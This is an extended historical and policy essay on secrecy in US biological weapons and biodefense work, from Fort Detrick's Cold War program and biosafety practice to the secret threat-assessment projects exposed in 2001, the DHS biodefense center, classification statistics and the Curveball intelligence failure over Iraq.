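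Other members kept quiet because they were afraid. In 1952 Richard Donovick, a researcher at a drug company's institute, privately asked the society's leaders to consider a resolution against biological warfare. Henry Scherp, the society's secretary, answered that many of its most esteemed members had worked on the weapons, which left it badly placed "to start riding a moral high horse." Donovick backed down, saying he was "not anxious to become a martyr." At a dinner in an officers' club, the Berkeley bacteriologist Michael Doudoroff criticized his university's ties to a Navy biological laboratory. Someone reported him, the FBI investigated, and he lost his federal research grant. He had also opposed the university's loyalty oath, so his remarks at the dinner may not have been the only reason. No secrecy rule had forbidden either man to speak, and part of what looks like a culture of secrecy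 in these years was fear of anticommunist investigators.

The society set up a permanent committee in 1955 to advise Detrick's scientists. Its members needed clearances, so the society's president might appoint people to a committee whose work he was not allowed to know about. Vogel finds that half of the society's presidents between 1930 and 1970 had some connection with weapons research. The count includes even those whose only connection was a wartime contract, but these ties help explain why critics had so little success.

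### Rosebury as an outsider

In 1942 Rosebury and the immunologist Elvin Kabat wrote a report for the Academy's scientists on which diseases might serve as weapons. Rosebury then worked at Detrick, returned to Columbia after the war, and began to argue against continuing the research. In April 1947 he and Kabat published a review of biological warfare that filled most of an issue of the *Journal of Immunology*. Mueller, who was about to judge the bacteriologists' resolution, campaigned for Columbia to fire them both.

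Rosebury's time at Detrick gave him authority but also restricted what he could say. When Luria asked him to support the 1947 resolution, Rosebury answered that he could not discuss the matter "as freely as I might wish", and suggested recruiting people who had never worked on the program. In *Peace or Pestilence*, his 1949 book for the general public, he had to show that each claim came from a published source and not from his memory of Detrick. Meanwhile, supporters of the program dismissed critics who had never worked at Detrick as ignorant of the facts.

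Political pressure drove Rosebury out of the campaign during the McCarthy years. When he returned in the 1960s, he mostly made moral arguments to lay audiences, which did not depend on secret facts. Scientists in the Pugwash movement, an international group concerned with weapons, collected published material, reasoned about what might exist in secret, and took their case to officials on both sides of the Cold War.

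### What Detrick published

Detrick published a good deal for a weapons laboratory. In November 1968 one of its officials, Harold Glassman, counted 1,375 scientific papers since the laboratory's founding, or about 60 a year if nearly all of them appeared after the war, and seven symposia since 1960. Detrick's supporters used these figures to defend it against critics, so they had reason to count generously. The total also leaves out research that stayed secret, so the share that was published cannot be calculated from it.

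The historian Peter Westwick, whom Vogel discusses, found that scientists in the government's nuclear laboratories created their own classified journals and conferences. Detrick's scientists relied much more on open journals and conferences. A liberal publication policy reassured recruits who worried about their later careers. In the 1960s Detrick also held open conferences to publicize previously classified findings on airborne microbes, because many civilian biologists doubted that these would work as weapons and so were little help when Detrick had to fight for its budget.

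In 1965, two Detrick information officers, George Nelson and Donald Hodge, surveyed the laboratory's scientists about how they communicated. Their figures show that many of the scientists had been there for more than a decade, with a peak among those hired around 1952 and 1953, and that many others had arrived within the previous few years. Vogel takes the number of recent arrivals as a sign of high turnover. Thomas Matney, a geneticist, joined Detrick as an Army officer to avoid the Korean War draft and used data from his work there for a doctorate at the University of Texas. He returned to Detrick for four years, then spent the rest of his career at Texas. If people like Matney learned to be secretive at Detrick, they took the habit to open universities, where it would have been little use to them. The long-serving scientists are more likely to have maintained any lasting culture.

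Not everyone who worked for Detrick could publish freely. Vernon Bryson, who studied bacterial genetics on an Army contract at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, could not publish most of his contract work.

### How containment became public

Detrick set up its safety division in 1943, partly to protect workers and partly because an outbreak in Frederick would have exposed the program. A year later the division had 86 people, about 4 percent of the camp's personnel. Rosebury, who caught a serious infection at Detrick in 1945, later wrote that the division's staff did a good job of keeping microbes away from the surrounding community, but he was more critical of their work protecting researchers.

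Arnold Wedum, a physician and bacteriologist, took over the division after the war and led it for 23 years. Microbiologists had generally relied on skill for protection and accepted some infections as part of the job. Wedum's group found that routine tasks such as pipetting and running a blender released microbes into the air, where even a skilled worker might breathe them in. The group therefore introduced enclosed cabinets, special ventilation and rules for each task to keep microbes away from workers. Infections fell, particularly in the 1960s, but never stopped. The program recorded 456 infections in all, three of them fatal.

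Civilian laboratories faced the same hazards, and Wedum's methods reached them partly through former Detrick scientists. One of these scientists, Edwin Lennette, put Detrick-style airlocks and ventilation into a new virus laboratory at Berkeley in the early 1950s, over the objections of its architects. Wedum's group also published papers and gave its accident figures to two Texas researchers who were surveying laboratory infections across the country, although many civilian laboratories refused to share theirs.

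The program's safety conferences had the most lasting effect. In April 1955 Wedum invited safety staff from the program's sites in Utah and Arkansas to a conference at Detrick. Attendees needed at least a secret clearance, and a security officer had to approve each paper, even though everyone there worked for the same program. Within a few years the organizers added unclassified sessions so that Department of Agriculture staff could come. In 1964 they made every session unclassified and admitted universities. Conference attendees founded the American Biological Safety Association in 1984. The National Institutes of Health consulted Wedum for its 1976 rules on genetic engineering, and in the early 1980s health agencies adopted the "biosafety levels" that laboratories still use to match precautions to microbes.

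Safety research was fairly easy to release because it revealed little about weapons, and civilian laboratories wanted it. It is the best example of secret biological work producing a public benefit, but it is weak evidence of how officials would treat research closer to the weapons.

### Open-air tests and the end of the program

The Army also released microbes outdoors, sometimes over American cities, to learn how an attack would spread. In 1950 a Navy ship sprayed San Francisco, without residents' knowledge, with a bacterium that scientists then thought harmless. The public learned of the test only in the 1970s, and in 1977 the Army told the Senate that it had carried out more than 200 open-air tests. Edward Nevin, a San Francisco lawyer, sued the government and lost. His grandfather had died of an infection with the same species shortly after the 1950 spraying. The connection remains unproven,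 but doctors in 1950 had no reason to look for one because the test was secret.

Silence about the program began to break down in 1967, when *Science* ran articles by the journalist Elinor Langer that mentioned the society's advisory committee. Many members were surprised to learn that the committee existed, although the society's documents had listed it for years. Alvin Clark, who led the society's Northern California branch, tried to arrange a public discussion. Riley Housewright, Detrick's scientific director and a recent president of the society, privately refused to send a "sacrificial goat" to face a biased audience. Members voted roughly 300 to 30 that year to keep the committee.

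A year later Luria, now the society's president, announced that its leaders had decided to end the committee, and praised this as an ethical stand against secret military research. The next day, members at the business meeting voted 172 to 58 to recommend bringing it back. Luria apologized for speaking as though he represented everyone, stopped talking about ethics, and won a mail ballot of the society's council that summer. Some who voted with him thought the committee was useless or embarrassing, and had no objection to the weapons research itself. Vogel argues that the years of silence had weakened Detrick's ties with younger members, so that few of them cared whether the link survived.

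On November 25, 1969, President Nixon renounced biological weapons and limited the country to defensive research. According to Vogel, an internal review had concluded that the offensive research was a political embarrassment with little military value. Scientists' protests contributed to that embarrassment, but a history based partly on a scientific society's archives may overstate the society's influence. In February 1970, Nixon extended the ban to toxins, which are poisons made by living things.

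In September 1975 William Colby, the director of the CIA, told a Senate committee that the agency still had a small stock of shellfish toxin and cobra venom. A CIA officer had kept it despite the president's order. Colby said that only two or three CIA officers at a time had been cleared for the agency's work at Fort Detrick and that they had written very little down. Because of this compartmentalization, almost nobody was in a position to notice that the CIA was disobeying the president.

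### What later biodefense inherited

Today's secrecy in biodefense may not come from Detrick, although other parts of the weapons program carried over. The most obvious is the site, where the Army still runs its infectious disease institute and Homeland Security later built a laboratory. Some staff also stayed. Wedum continued to work at Detrick until his death in 1976, for a contractor to the National Cancer Institute, which took over much of the site in 1972. But Detrick lost hundreds of employees in 1970, and Housewright left for private industry. Safety practice carried over most completely and has spread far beyond biodefense.

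Vogel concludes that the basic structure of the secrecy system, which took its present form in the early 1950s, continues today. That is true of classification levels, clearances and need-to-know, but these came from the War Department and applied to the whole military, not just Detrick. Old classification guides are a more specific link to Detrick, since officials deciding after 1969 which defensive findings to protect would naturally have started from the guides they had. To prove this, a historian would have to compare successive guides and show that their wording survived.

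The claim that attitudes carried over from the offensive program to biodefense rests on similarities between the arguments made for each. Detrick's supporters dismissed outside critics as uninformed and justified their work by what an unseen enemy might be doing. The sociologist Brian Balmer, whose work Vogel discusses, found that British weapons scientists similarly reasoned from worst cases. People who defend biodefense secrecy today sometimes use similar arguments, but any group that keeps secrets and worries about a hidden opponent might arrive at them independently.

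The history of the Army's institute after 1969 also counts against the idea that biodefense inherited its secrecy directly from the weapons program. Okutani (2007) reports in *Structuring Biodefense* that after the weapons program, the country organized its biodefense as unclassified medical research at the institute, which improved vaccines and treatments without a secret offensive program alongside. If Detrick had handed down a habit of secrecy, it should have been strongest in the laboratory that took over its site. Okutani describes the government as "again imposing secrecy" on important parts of biodefense, including threat assessment, in response to the attacks of 2001, and argues that this would make the country less safe. Some agencies had already run secret defensive projects in the 1990s, so the break in secrecy was not complete. Still, the evidence fits officials reviving existing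 rules after a new attack better than a culture passed down without interruption from the weapons program.

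## Case reports of secret defensive projects and the suspicion they caused

On September 4, 2001, *The New York Times* revealed three secret projects in which the CIA and the Defense Department had copied, or planned to copy, steps an enemy might take toward a biological weapon. The work began under President Clinton, and the Bush administration intended to expand it. Officials called it purely defensive, but some people who knew about it thought it violated the Biological Weapons Convention or came close to doing so.

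Much of what outsiders know about the projects comes from the three reporters and their unnamed sources. *A New Treaty Issue* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001) gave a shorter version of the story the next day. Victoria Clarke, the Pentagon's spokeswoman, gave the government's side on September 4, when she confirmed parts of the story to the press (transcript in U.S. Department of Defense, *News Briefing*, 2001).

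### Clear Vision, Bacchus and Jefferson

Clear Vision was a CIA project that ran from 1997 to 2000. The agency feared that a small Soviet-designed germ bomb was for sale abroad. Seth Brugger writes in *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted* that the agency tried to obtain one and failed, so it decided to build a model and test how well it spread its contents. Battelle, an Ohio research contractor, did the work. The model had no fuse, and the testers filled it with a harmless substitute for a real agent. Intelligence officials told Miller and colleagues that lawyers at the CIA and the White House had found the work defensive and therefore legal. Other officials argued that a weapon is by definition meant to do harm, whoever builds it.

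The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, a Pentagon unit, ran Bacchus in 1999 and 2000 to find out whether terrorists could build an anthrax factory from ordinary commercial equipment without any government noticing. Its staff built a small plant in the Nevada desert and looked for signs that might reveal one like it. Clarke said the project had used only harmless simulants. She also said lawyers had reviewed all of the work under discussion, but gave no details of a review of Bacchus.

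Jefferson was a broader Defense Intelligence Agency effort, under way since 1997, to avoid being surprised by new chemical and biological threats. In early 2001 the agency began planning to reproduce a modified anthrax strain that Russian scientists had described in a journal in 1997. It wanted to know whether the vaccine given to American troops would work against the strain. The United States had asked Russia for a sample, and a Russian laboratory applied for permission to export one in August 2001. Clarke said that nobody in the United States had made the strain. The agency's director wanted more legal review, consultation with other agencies and briefings of Congress before going ahead. The reviews so far had found the plan legal, and the Pentagon meant to proceed.

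In 2006 *The Washington Post* contradicted this, reporting that a secret Pentagon project had already re-created a modified Soviet strain in the late 1990s. SecurityInfoWatch reprinted the article as *The Secretive Fight Against Bioterror* (2006). The newspaper may have mistaken a plan to make the strain for finished work, or Clarke may not have known everything. Outsiders can't even determine whether the strain existed when she spoke.

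The United States mentioned none of the three projects in its annual treaty declarations before the newspaper story. In his 2004 article *Biological Threat Assessment*, Jonathan Tucker wrote that the Bush administration seemed to justify this by implying that the declarations covered only the Defense Department. That might excuse leaving out Clear Vision, which was a CIA project, but not Bacchus, which was a Defense Department project.

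### Who knew about all three

Former senior officials told Miller and colleagues that even the White House had not known the full extent of the work. The Pentagon had not told it about the Nevada plant, and Clinton, who was intensely interested in germ weapons, never received a briefing on the projects. But Clarke said that all of the work had been "thoroughly briefed", including to Congress. She may have been right about Jefferson, the project she knew best. Nearly all the details she gave were about it, and she referred reporters to the CIA for the bomb and to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency for the Nevada plant.

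Need-to-know makes it likely that no one will review secret projects together. Each agency could consult its own lawyers, brief its own list of people and make a reasonable case for its own project. Some Clinton officials were more worried about the projects in combination. As in the aggregation argument about harmless facts, a model bomb, a germ factory and a more potent strain of anthrax looked like a weapons program when taken together. Washington would have protested sharply if North Korea had been responsible for them. A former senior White House official conceded that someone should have had the job of checking the projects against the country's arms-control promises.

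### What the treaty allows

The legal case for the projects starts from the fact that Article I, which contains the treaty's ban, doesn't mention research. Henry Kissinger's memorandum of November 1969, which put Nixon's decision into effect, allowed research into "offensive aspects" of biological agents when it was necessary for developing defenses. Kissinger did not specify which research met that condition. In December 1975 his successor, Brent Scowcroft, issued a list of permitted activities that included "vulnerability studies" and work on masks, filters and detectors.

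Tucker notes that Scowcroft's list did not include creating new pathogens or weapon techniques, and concludes that the secret studies clearly went beyond it. "Clearly" seems too strong, since a mock factory might count as a vulnerability study. But officials had once read the rules more strictly. In 1989 the commander of the Army's infectious disease institute, David Huxsoll, told a Senate committee that the treaty prohibited research to make microbes more virulent, more stable, or easier to spread.

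Once work goes beyond research, the legality of holding germs and toxins depends on purpose and quantity, under the first paragraph of Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention. According to Arms Control Today's *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention*, most Western members reject measuring compliance by fixed amounts because the ban depends on purpose.

Jefferson does fairly well when judged against Article I of the treaty. In *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent*, Christian Enemark compared each project with the article's wording. He thought the fairer reading was that Jefferson's planners wanted a small amount of a known threat to develop protection against it, but he still had some doubt about any military effort to copy a germ that might defeat a vaccine. Clarke told reporters that the treaty allows "small, limited quantities" of a known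 agent, but Article I has no such phrase. It requires only that the quantity be justified, and Clarke could not yet say how much the Pentagon wanted.

The model bomb may have violated the treaty even if it was built for defense. The second paragraph of Article I bans weapons and equipment "designed" to use biological agents for hostile purposes, and it has no exception for protective work. Enemark argues that "designed" refers to how an object is engineered, not what its owner intends. A rifle used to stir paint is still designed to fire bullets. James Leonard, who led the American delegation in the treaty negotiations, supports this reading. He said the negotiators never meant to allow delivery devices for defense, because any country could then build all the parts of a weapon and call them defensive.

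A government lawyer could answer that the CIA's model bomb, which had no fuse, was designed for testing and was never a weapon. The federal statute against biological weapons exempts delivery systems held for peaceful purposes, so CIA officials could have obeyed American law while breaking the treaty. The arguments for and against the legality of Bacchus are both weaker than those for the bomb. The plant made only a harmless product, but Enemark thought the ban on equipment could be read as covering it, and he called its legality questionable at best.

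Some lawyers reject any test of "defensive intent." David Fidler of Indiana University told *The Washington Post* that such a test does not reflect what the treaty says, because its text never distinguishes defensive from offensive activities. He is right about the wording, although the reference to "protective" purposes in the first paragraph draws much the same distinction.

### Showing intent while keeping the work secret

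A government that justifies a project by its intentions has to persuade others of them. It can declare the project, publish the results, let foreign scientists take part or admit inspectors. Secrecy rules out most of these, so other governments must judge the project mainly by what it would enable the country to do. They have good reason not to accept assurances, because the Soviet Union's Biopreparat organization, set up in 1973, posed as a drug and vaccine enterprise while developing biological weapons.

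Tucker describes a biological security dilemma in which one country studies an attack in order to defend itself, a rival sees a new capability and starts similar work, and the first country then has a new threat to study. American officials also see possible weapons capabilities in other countries' research. Enemark cites a 2005 report in which the State Department accused China of keeping parts of an offensive program. The department also mentioned Chinese military research on airborne bacteria and viruses, which the scientists had published in open journals, as technology that could be useful for weapons.

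So openness doesn't always remove suspicion, and it didn't in 1969. Ken Alibek, a senior Soviet weapons scientist who later defected, recalled that he and his colleagues "didn't believe a word of Nixon's announcement", although the United States was destroying its stockpile and some 2,200 people lost their jobs. His account supports the critics' claim that rivals assume the worst, but it also suggests that a slightly longer annual declaration would not have changed Soviet minds.

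Foreign governments said little in public about the 2001 disclosures. Brugger found that European states had stayed silent, even though the United States had just rejected a draft agreement they supported, which would have added declarations and inspections to the treaty. One European official told him privately that the disclosures would make it "much easier for others to claim" that their own work was legitimate biodefense. The official also expected the attacks of September 11, which came a week after the story, to soften criticism of the United States. Leonard thought arguable treaty violations seldom become big issues unless some government has another reason to raise them.

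Russia objected to the Pentagon's plan to copy an anthrax strain, although Russians had made that strain first. According to Disarmament Diplomacy's *Controversial US Biological Warfare Research* (2001), Alexander Gorbovsky of the Russian Munitions Agency said that developing vaccines was legal but that developing a new anthrax strain would violate the ban on biological weapons.

Administration officials told Miller and colleagues that the need to keep such projects secret was a significant reason for rejecting the draft inspection agreement. Under the draft, inspectors could probably have visited the Battelle laboratory chosen to make the anthrax strain. Asked whether secrecy about these projects had played a part, Clarke answered "Absolutely not", but then listed the exposure of American biodefense capabilities among the draft's faults. Her statements are hard to reconcile unless she meant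 only that these particular projects were not the deciding reason.

### A mobile laboratory for training commandos

In July 2003 *The New York Times* reported another secret project, a mobile germ plant that was "real in all its parts" but never "plugged in" to make weapons, according to an extract posted by OODA Loop. American commandos trained on it in the months before the invasion of Iraq, where the government expected them to find similar vehicles. *Exposed*, a Democracy Now! summary broadcast at the time, said that the unit might have violated the treaty. The legal question resembles the one about Bacchus, except that the builders of the mobile unit apparently never ran it.

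The newspaper connected the unit with Steven Hatfill, a scientist who had worked on it and whom the Justice Department was then calling a "person of interest" in the anthrax letters case. The department never charged him and cleared him in 2008. A training aid had become part of a murder investigation, which shows how suspicion about one secret can spread to another.

Secret defensive work may also have misled the government that paid for it. In a paper hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, the weapons scholar Milton Leitenberg judged that the vehicle was almost certainly for training. But he could not rule out that CIA officials also took it as reassurance that Iraq had mobile germ plants, which it did not. Leitenberg had no direct evidence of this, but the mistake is plausible because an analyst who had seen a working model might more readily believe that Iraq had the real thing.

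### The center at Fort Detrick

After the anthrax letters, the Department of Homeland Security turned threat characterization from a few scattered projects into a permanent program at the National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center. Half of the center does this work, and the other half does forensics. Construction of its building at Fort Detrick began in June 2006. That December, a subsidiary of Battelle, the contractor for Clear Vision, won the contract to run the center.

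The Department of Homeland Security's biodefense center was designed so that officials could certify the entire building as a secure facility for compartmented intelligence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center* (2007). Such a facility is more often a single room. According to the contract documents, the center would have 120 staff, over 95 percent of whom would eventually need top secret clearances with access to compartments. Clearing so many people lets more scientists in the building discuss a problem with each other. Gerald Epstein accepted the need for some secrecy but said that making it the default for the whole center "seems like overkill."

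Early descriptions of the center's work added to the suspicion. In a February 2004 lecture, its deputy director, George Korch, summed up its tasks as "Acquire, Grow, Modify, Store, Stabilize, Package, Disperse". Enemark remarks that the same words would describe an offensive program. The slides appeared briefly on a department website, but officials took them down after critics found them. Penrose Albright, a former assistant secretary of the department, said the center would make "biowarfare pathogens" to study them.

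Other officials described narrower limits. Gerald Parker, who ran the department's threat analysis program, said the center would not make germs more dangerous just to answer "what-if" questions, but might test an enhanced germ if validated information, secret or public, indicated that somebody else had made one. Bernard Courtney, the center's scientific director, promised to study only credible threats and nothing "dreamed up out of the mind of a novelist." This rule is sensible and would have permitted Jefferson's plan, but outsiders can't check whether the center is following it when the information is secret.

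Homeland Security checks its compliance with the treaty internally. A directive of August 2005 set up a compliance office, separate from the offices that manage research, and a Compliance Review Group of senior officials. By 2007 they were reviewing every project at the center before it began, and they could demand more information from the researchers. If the group could not agree, the secretary of homeland security reportedly decided.

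This is better than what the Clinton officials described, because someone is now responsible for reviewing all the center's projects. But the reviewers still work for the department that wants the research, and some of them oversee the research areas concerned. Tucker argued that lawyers in this position may feel pressure to find loopholes. He wanted a board drawn from several agencies, including the State Department, which leads on interpreting arms-control treaties. He also wanted the congressional intelligence committees to receive reports on secret projects. An internal group also can't tell whether its department's work would look alarming next to a CIA project if none of its members know about that project.

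The outside checks were weaker. The government's advisory board on risky biological research had no authority over classified projects. A National Academies committee advised the center on science but not on treaty compliance. Courtney said the center would bring in three or four independent scientists at a time to review controversial experiments. These reviewers needed clearances, so a critic without one would have to trust their conclusions.

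The department later awarded Battelle another contract to run the center, worth up to $480.6 million over ten years, according to Defense Daily's *DHS Awards Battelle $481 Million To Manage Biodefense Center*. Little about the center's threat characterization seems to have become public in 2025 or 2026. Its forensic work was more visible, with Infection Control Today (2026) reporting that the center had received more than 1,000 samples from a suspected illegal laboratory in Las Vegas. *DHS plans 'large investments' in biosurveillance as it ramps up capabilities* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported in September 2026 that Homeland Security's science directorate, which set up the center, was planning large investments in disease surveillance and more testing sites. A month earlier, a scientist had told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the change of administration had disrupted federal biosecurity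 work. The department does not appear to have announced any change to the center's treaty review.

### How much could be public

Courtney defended secrecy by saying that "we don't need to be showing perpetrators the holes in our defense." This argument is persuasive for test results. If the Pentagon had found that its anthrax vaccine failed against the Russian strain, publishing the finding would have shown an enemy which strain to use without immediately giving soldiers a better vaccine. Publishing only favorable results wouldn't work for long either, because readers would learn to interpret silence as failure.

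The argument for secrecy is much weaker when applied to a project's existence. Jefferson's existence was never classified, according to Clarke. When a reporter asked whether disclosing all three projects had done harm, she said she didn't think the level of detail revealed had harmed the program. She was speaking on the day of the story, too early to know, and had an interest in playing down any harm. Her answer is still striking because she was defending the secrecy.

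Tucker proposed that the U.S. government list every biodefense project in its annual declaration, including the classified ones, but leave out technical details that could help an attacker. Homeland Security already did something similar with its assessment of biological risks, keeping the results secret but letting the National Academies review the method. The United States also began posting its declarations online with the one for 2004. But a list would reassure foreign governments only if they believed it was complete, and after 2001 they had a reason to doubt that.

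The declarations remain weak. Shearer, Potter and colleagues (2025), in *BWC confidence-building measures*, still found low participation, doubts about accuracy and restricted access to many forms. Stiefel, Essix and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Transparency for Bioscience Research and Development*, collected other options for the treaty's members to consider. Concern about appearances has also spread to AI testing. In 2024 the White House told agencies planning classified tests of AI models to make sure that nobody mistook the tests for weapons development.

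The critics' prediction that other countries would copy American secrecy is harder to test. By 2006 India, China and Cuba were among the countries building high-security laboratories, and some experts spoke of a "global biodefense boom". Those countries also had other reasons to build them, including natural epidemics and, according to one American biologist, prestige. No public evidence shows that any government started a weapons program because of Clear Vision, Bacchus or Jefferson, but a government that had done so would be unlikely to announce it.

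### Projects that nobody outside can count

Tucker wrote that the United States had conducted an unknown number of classified threat studies since the mid-1990s. The few that have been exposed are enough to show that the annual declarations were incomplete, that lawyers inside the government disagreed about the treaty, and that a president could be unaware of work done in his name.

Case reports can't show how common secret defensive projects were, or whether most were as close to the legal line as the exposed ones. Officials who think a project is illegal have a stronger motive to talk to reporters than those who find their work routine, so the exposed projects may be more legally doubtful than the rest. But reporters are least likely to hear about projects that only a handful of people know about. The CIA's hidden toxin stock, for example, stayed secret for five years. These two effects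 work in opposite directions, and without a list of the unexposed projects, nobody can say which is larger.

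## Inquiries into overclassification and source protection in biological threat assessment

Official inquiries can sometimes demand the files on secret projects, so they give a better view of how secrecy goes wrong than reporters, who rely on people willing to talk. Two inquiries dealt directly with biological threats. In 2005 a presidential commission explained how intelligence agencies came to believe in Iraqi germ laboratories that did not exist, and in 2008 a scientific committee reviewed the government's secret ranking of bioterrorism risks.

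### Secret content and secret sources

An agency may withhold a finding because of its content, such as the fact that a detector misses some samples, or because of how the agency obtained it. Suppose an agency learns that a foreign institute keeps a common vaccine strain of anthrax in a particular freezer. Many laboratories have the strain, so an attacker would learn nothing from the fact. But if only four people have a key to the freezer and the agency published the fact, the institute's security officers would know whom to question.

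One way to tell the two reasons for secrecy apart is to ask what would change if a newspaper discovered the same fact independently. A dangerous method would be just as dangerous in print, but the agency could discuss the freezer by citing the newspaper, with much less risk to its informant. The two kinds of secret also last for different lengths of time, since a weakness stops mattering once engineers repair it, whereas an informant may need protection for life.

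A "secret" marking looks the same in both cases. Classification guides are supposed to give the reasons, but three of the nine that the Information Security Oversight Office examined in fiscal year 2024 gave no specific reasons or left too much to the user's judgment. Someone working from such a guide may not know whether rewriting a sentence to hide its source would make it releasable.

The presidential WMD Commission, led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, had to withhold the identity of al-Qa'ida's main biological agent from its public report. Its *Case Study* of al-Qa'ida in Afghanistan (2005) calls the agent only "Agent X". It describes a biological program that had run at several sites for two years before September 11, 2001, and was further along than American analysts had thought. The commission explained that a fuller public account could help al-Qa'ida and other adversaries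 defeat American intelligence. CBS News' *Al Qaeda's Bio Weapons* said the name was withheld to keep al-Qa'ida from knowing what the government had learned.

Al-Qa'ida already knew which microbe it was working on, so disclosing the name would have given it no new biological information. Another group might have learned which agent al-Qa'ida preferred, which would be a reason to protect the content as well as the source. Readers of the public version can't tell how much this reason mattered.

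### What the official figures measure

Nobody has published a reliable figure for how much biological information the government classifies wrongly. The Moynihan Commission concluded in 1997, after extensive hearings, that the secrecy system was broken. Hearings are a good way to collect expert judgment, but they do not produce an error rate. The Reducing Over-Classification Act of 2010 required inspectors general to evaluate their own agencies, so their reviews are organized by department, not by subject.

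The longest series of government-wide figures covers original classification decisions, or new secrets. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2017) reported that agencies created 39,240 in 2016, the fewest since record-keeping began in 1980. A decade earlier, the figure was more than 230,000 a year. But FAS warned against reading much into the fall, because the totals combine dozens of agency estimates based on sampling. The reported total rose 49 percent in 2017, to 58,501, and outsiders can't tell whether officials created that many more secrets or estimated differently. In a letter on fiscal year 2018, the director of the Information Security Oversight Office wrote that modernizing its data collection would take several years.

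Even perfect totals would not show how often officials are wrong to classify information. According to the oversight office's report for fiscal year 2024, issued in August 2025, inspectors read 161 classified documents at five agencies and found errors or discrepancies in 34 percent, or about 55 documents. The most common error was a missing source list in a document that cited "multiple sources". Others included the wrong duration of secrecy and faulty "classified by" lines. The inspectors also check whether documents are classified too highly, but the office gives no separate figure for that, so 34 percent is not a rate of overclassification.

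The sample also provides little information about biodefense. The five agencies appear to have been the departments of Agriculture, Commerce and the Interior, the Agency for International Development, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, of which only Agriculture has a large role in biodefense. Four of the five mainly used other agencies' secrets, and the inspectors had trouble finding documents to read.

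Agencies' reports of their own spending are no more reliable. They told the office that investigating people for clearances cost $1.5 billion in fiscal year 2021, about $714 million in 2022, about $300 million in 2023 and just over $983 million in 2024. The office could not say whether spending had changed that much or agencies had changed their accounting.

Appeals provide a different kind of evidence. In fiscal year 2024, an interagency panel that hears requests for declassification ruled on 33 documents. It released 20 in full and 6 in part, and kept 7 secret, so it disagreed at least partly with the agencies about 79 percent of them. That rate cannot be applied to all secrets, because people appeal when they think they have a good case. Many of the documents were also old, including a set about Laos in 1961, and officials may have been right to classify them at the time. The panel decided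 14 appeals that year and closed 44 others without a ruling. At that pace, the roughly 1,200 still waiting would take about 20 years to clear, even if nobody filed another.

None of these figures separates biology from other subjects. For that, the best evidence is a detailed account of a single failure.

### The source behind Iraq's mobile laboratories

In a joint National Intelligence Estimate issued in October 2002, the US intelligence agencies stated with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. They also said that it had mobile plants for making more. Investigators concluded after the invasion that Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons in 1991 and 1992, and they found no mobile program. The WMD Commission's staff had full access to the agencies' files on the subject, and the Commission's *Case Study* of Iraq (2005) traces the claim about mobile plants almost entirely to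 one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball.

A foreign intelligence service, which the commission does not name, controlled access to Curveball. It questioned him itself and told the Americans that he would refuse to speak to them. It passed its results to the Defense HUMINT Service, the Pentagon's branch for intelligence from human sources, which sent other agencies almost 100 reports between January 2000 and September 2001. The Pentagon branch never tried to check whether he was honest. Its officials saw themselves as a "conduit" and left the question to the analysts who read the reports. But the analysts could judge only whether his story was consistent and technically plausible, which would not rule out a well-prepared lie.

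One American met Curveball, in May 2000. Curveball had claimed to have been present at an accident that killed several coworkers, and the American wanted to find out whether he had been exposed to a biological agent or vaccinated against one. The result was inconclusive. The American noticed that Curveball had a bad hangover and spoke excellent English, although the foreign intelligence service had said he spoke none. By early 2001 the service was describing him as "out of control" and could not find him. In April 2002 a second foreign service told the CIA that much of his reporting was probably true, but that some of his behavior was typical of fabricators.

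Satellite pictures also contradicted Curveball, showing a wall across the route he said the mobile plants took at one site. Analysts dismissed this evidence and speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive satellites. They had badly underestimated Iraq's weapons programs before the 1991 war, and now treated a lack of evidence as a sign that Iraq was hiding them well.

The CIA's weapons analysts knew about most of these problems. Their lead analyst on Iraqi biological weapons had close relations with a division of the CIA's operations directorate, which runs spies and deals with foreign services, and so received the division's messages about Curveball. Analysts at other agencies saw Curveball's reports but not the messages about him.

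The estimate cited multiple sources for the mobile plants. These were Curveball, who provided roughly 100 reports, and three other people, who provided one each. One of the three later recanted. Another, connected with an Iraqi exile group, was a known fabricator. The Pentagon branch had issued a warning about him in May 2002 but had not recalled his report, and analysts began using it again two months later. The estimate also called Curveball "credible", apparently meaning only that what he described was technically possible.

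### Doubts that did not reach Powell

In the autumn of 2002, a CIA division chief had lunch with a representative of the foreign service and asked to see Curveball. The representative said that Curveball was "crazy", had suffered a nervous breakdown and might be a fabricator. He added that his service would deny this in public to avoid embarrassment. The division chief passed the remarks on but thought they were unimportant, because he assumed the agencies had other evidence. Neither he nor most of the CIA's operations staff knew how much the agency's analysts relied on Curveball.

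On December 19 the two sides argued at a meeting called by an assistant to John McLaughlin, the CIA's deputy director. One of the division chief's subordinates said that nobody had properly checked Curveball and that the apparent corroboration showed only that he had been to certain places. The weapons analyst replied that Curveball's reports were detailed, accurate and supported by another source. The assistant regarded the analyst as the expert on the case, and he played down the doubts in his summary of the meeting.

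That summary listed five reasons for believing Curveball, including that American contractors had replicated his design and found that it worked. In Aftergood (2006), *A Postscript on Mobile Iraqi BW Labs*, Milton Leitenberg concludes that the contractors never did this and apparently produced only drawings. If so, the mobile unit American commandos trained on before the invasion was not a copy of Curveball's design.

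Secretary of State Colin Powell described the mobile plants to the United Nations Security Council on February 5, 2003, after spending several days trying to remove doubtful intelligence from his speech. The division chief told the commission that he had cut Curveball's material from a draft, warned McLaughlin in person, and mentioned the problem to George Tenet, the CIA's director, by telephone the night before the speech. McLaughlin did not remember any such meeting, and Tenet denied discussing the problem. The commission was confident that McLaughlin had heard doubts in some form, but it found no evidence that anyone had told Powell about them.

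A Pentagon official who knew about the warning on the exile group's fabricator attended both of the final review sessions for Powell's speech. He did not object, and later said he had not known that the passage came from that man. The commission concluded that the Pentagon branch, which had itself handled the man's report, had not properly reviewed beforehand the information Powell was considering.

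The Carnegie Endowment (2004) compared the classified estimate with the public version and found that the public version left out important caveats, including the sentence "We lack specific information on many key aspects of Iraq's WMD program." There was a security reason to omit this sentence, because it would have told Iraq something about the limits of American spying. But the agencies removed the warning while keeping the conclusions, so the public version sounded more certain than the classified one.

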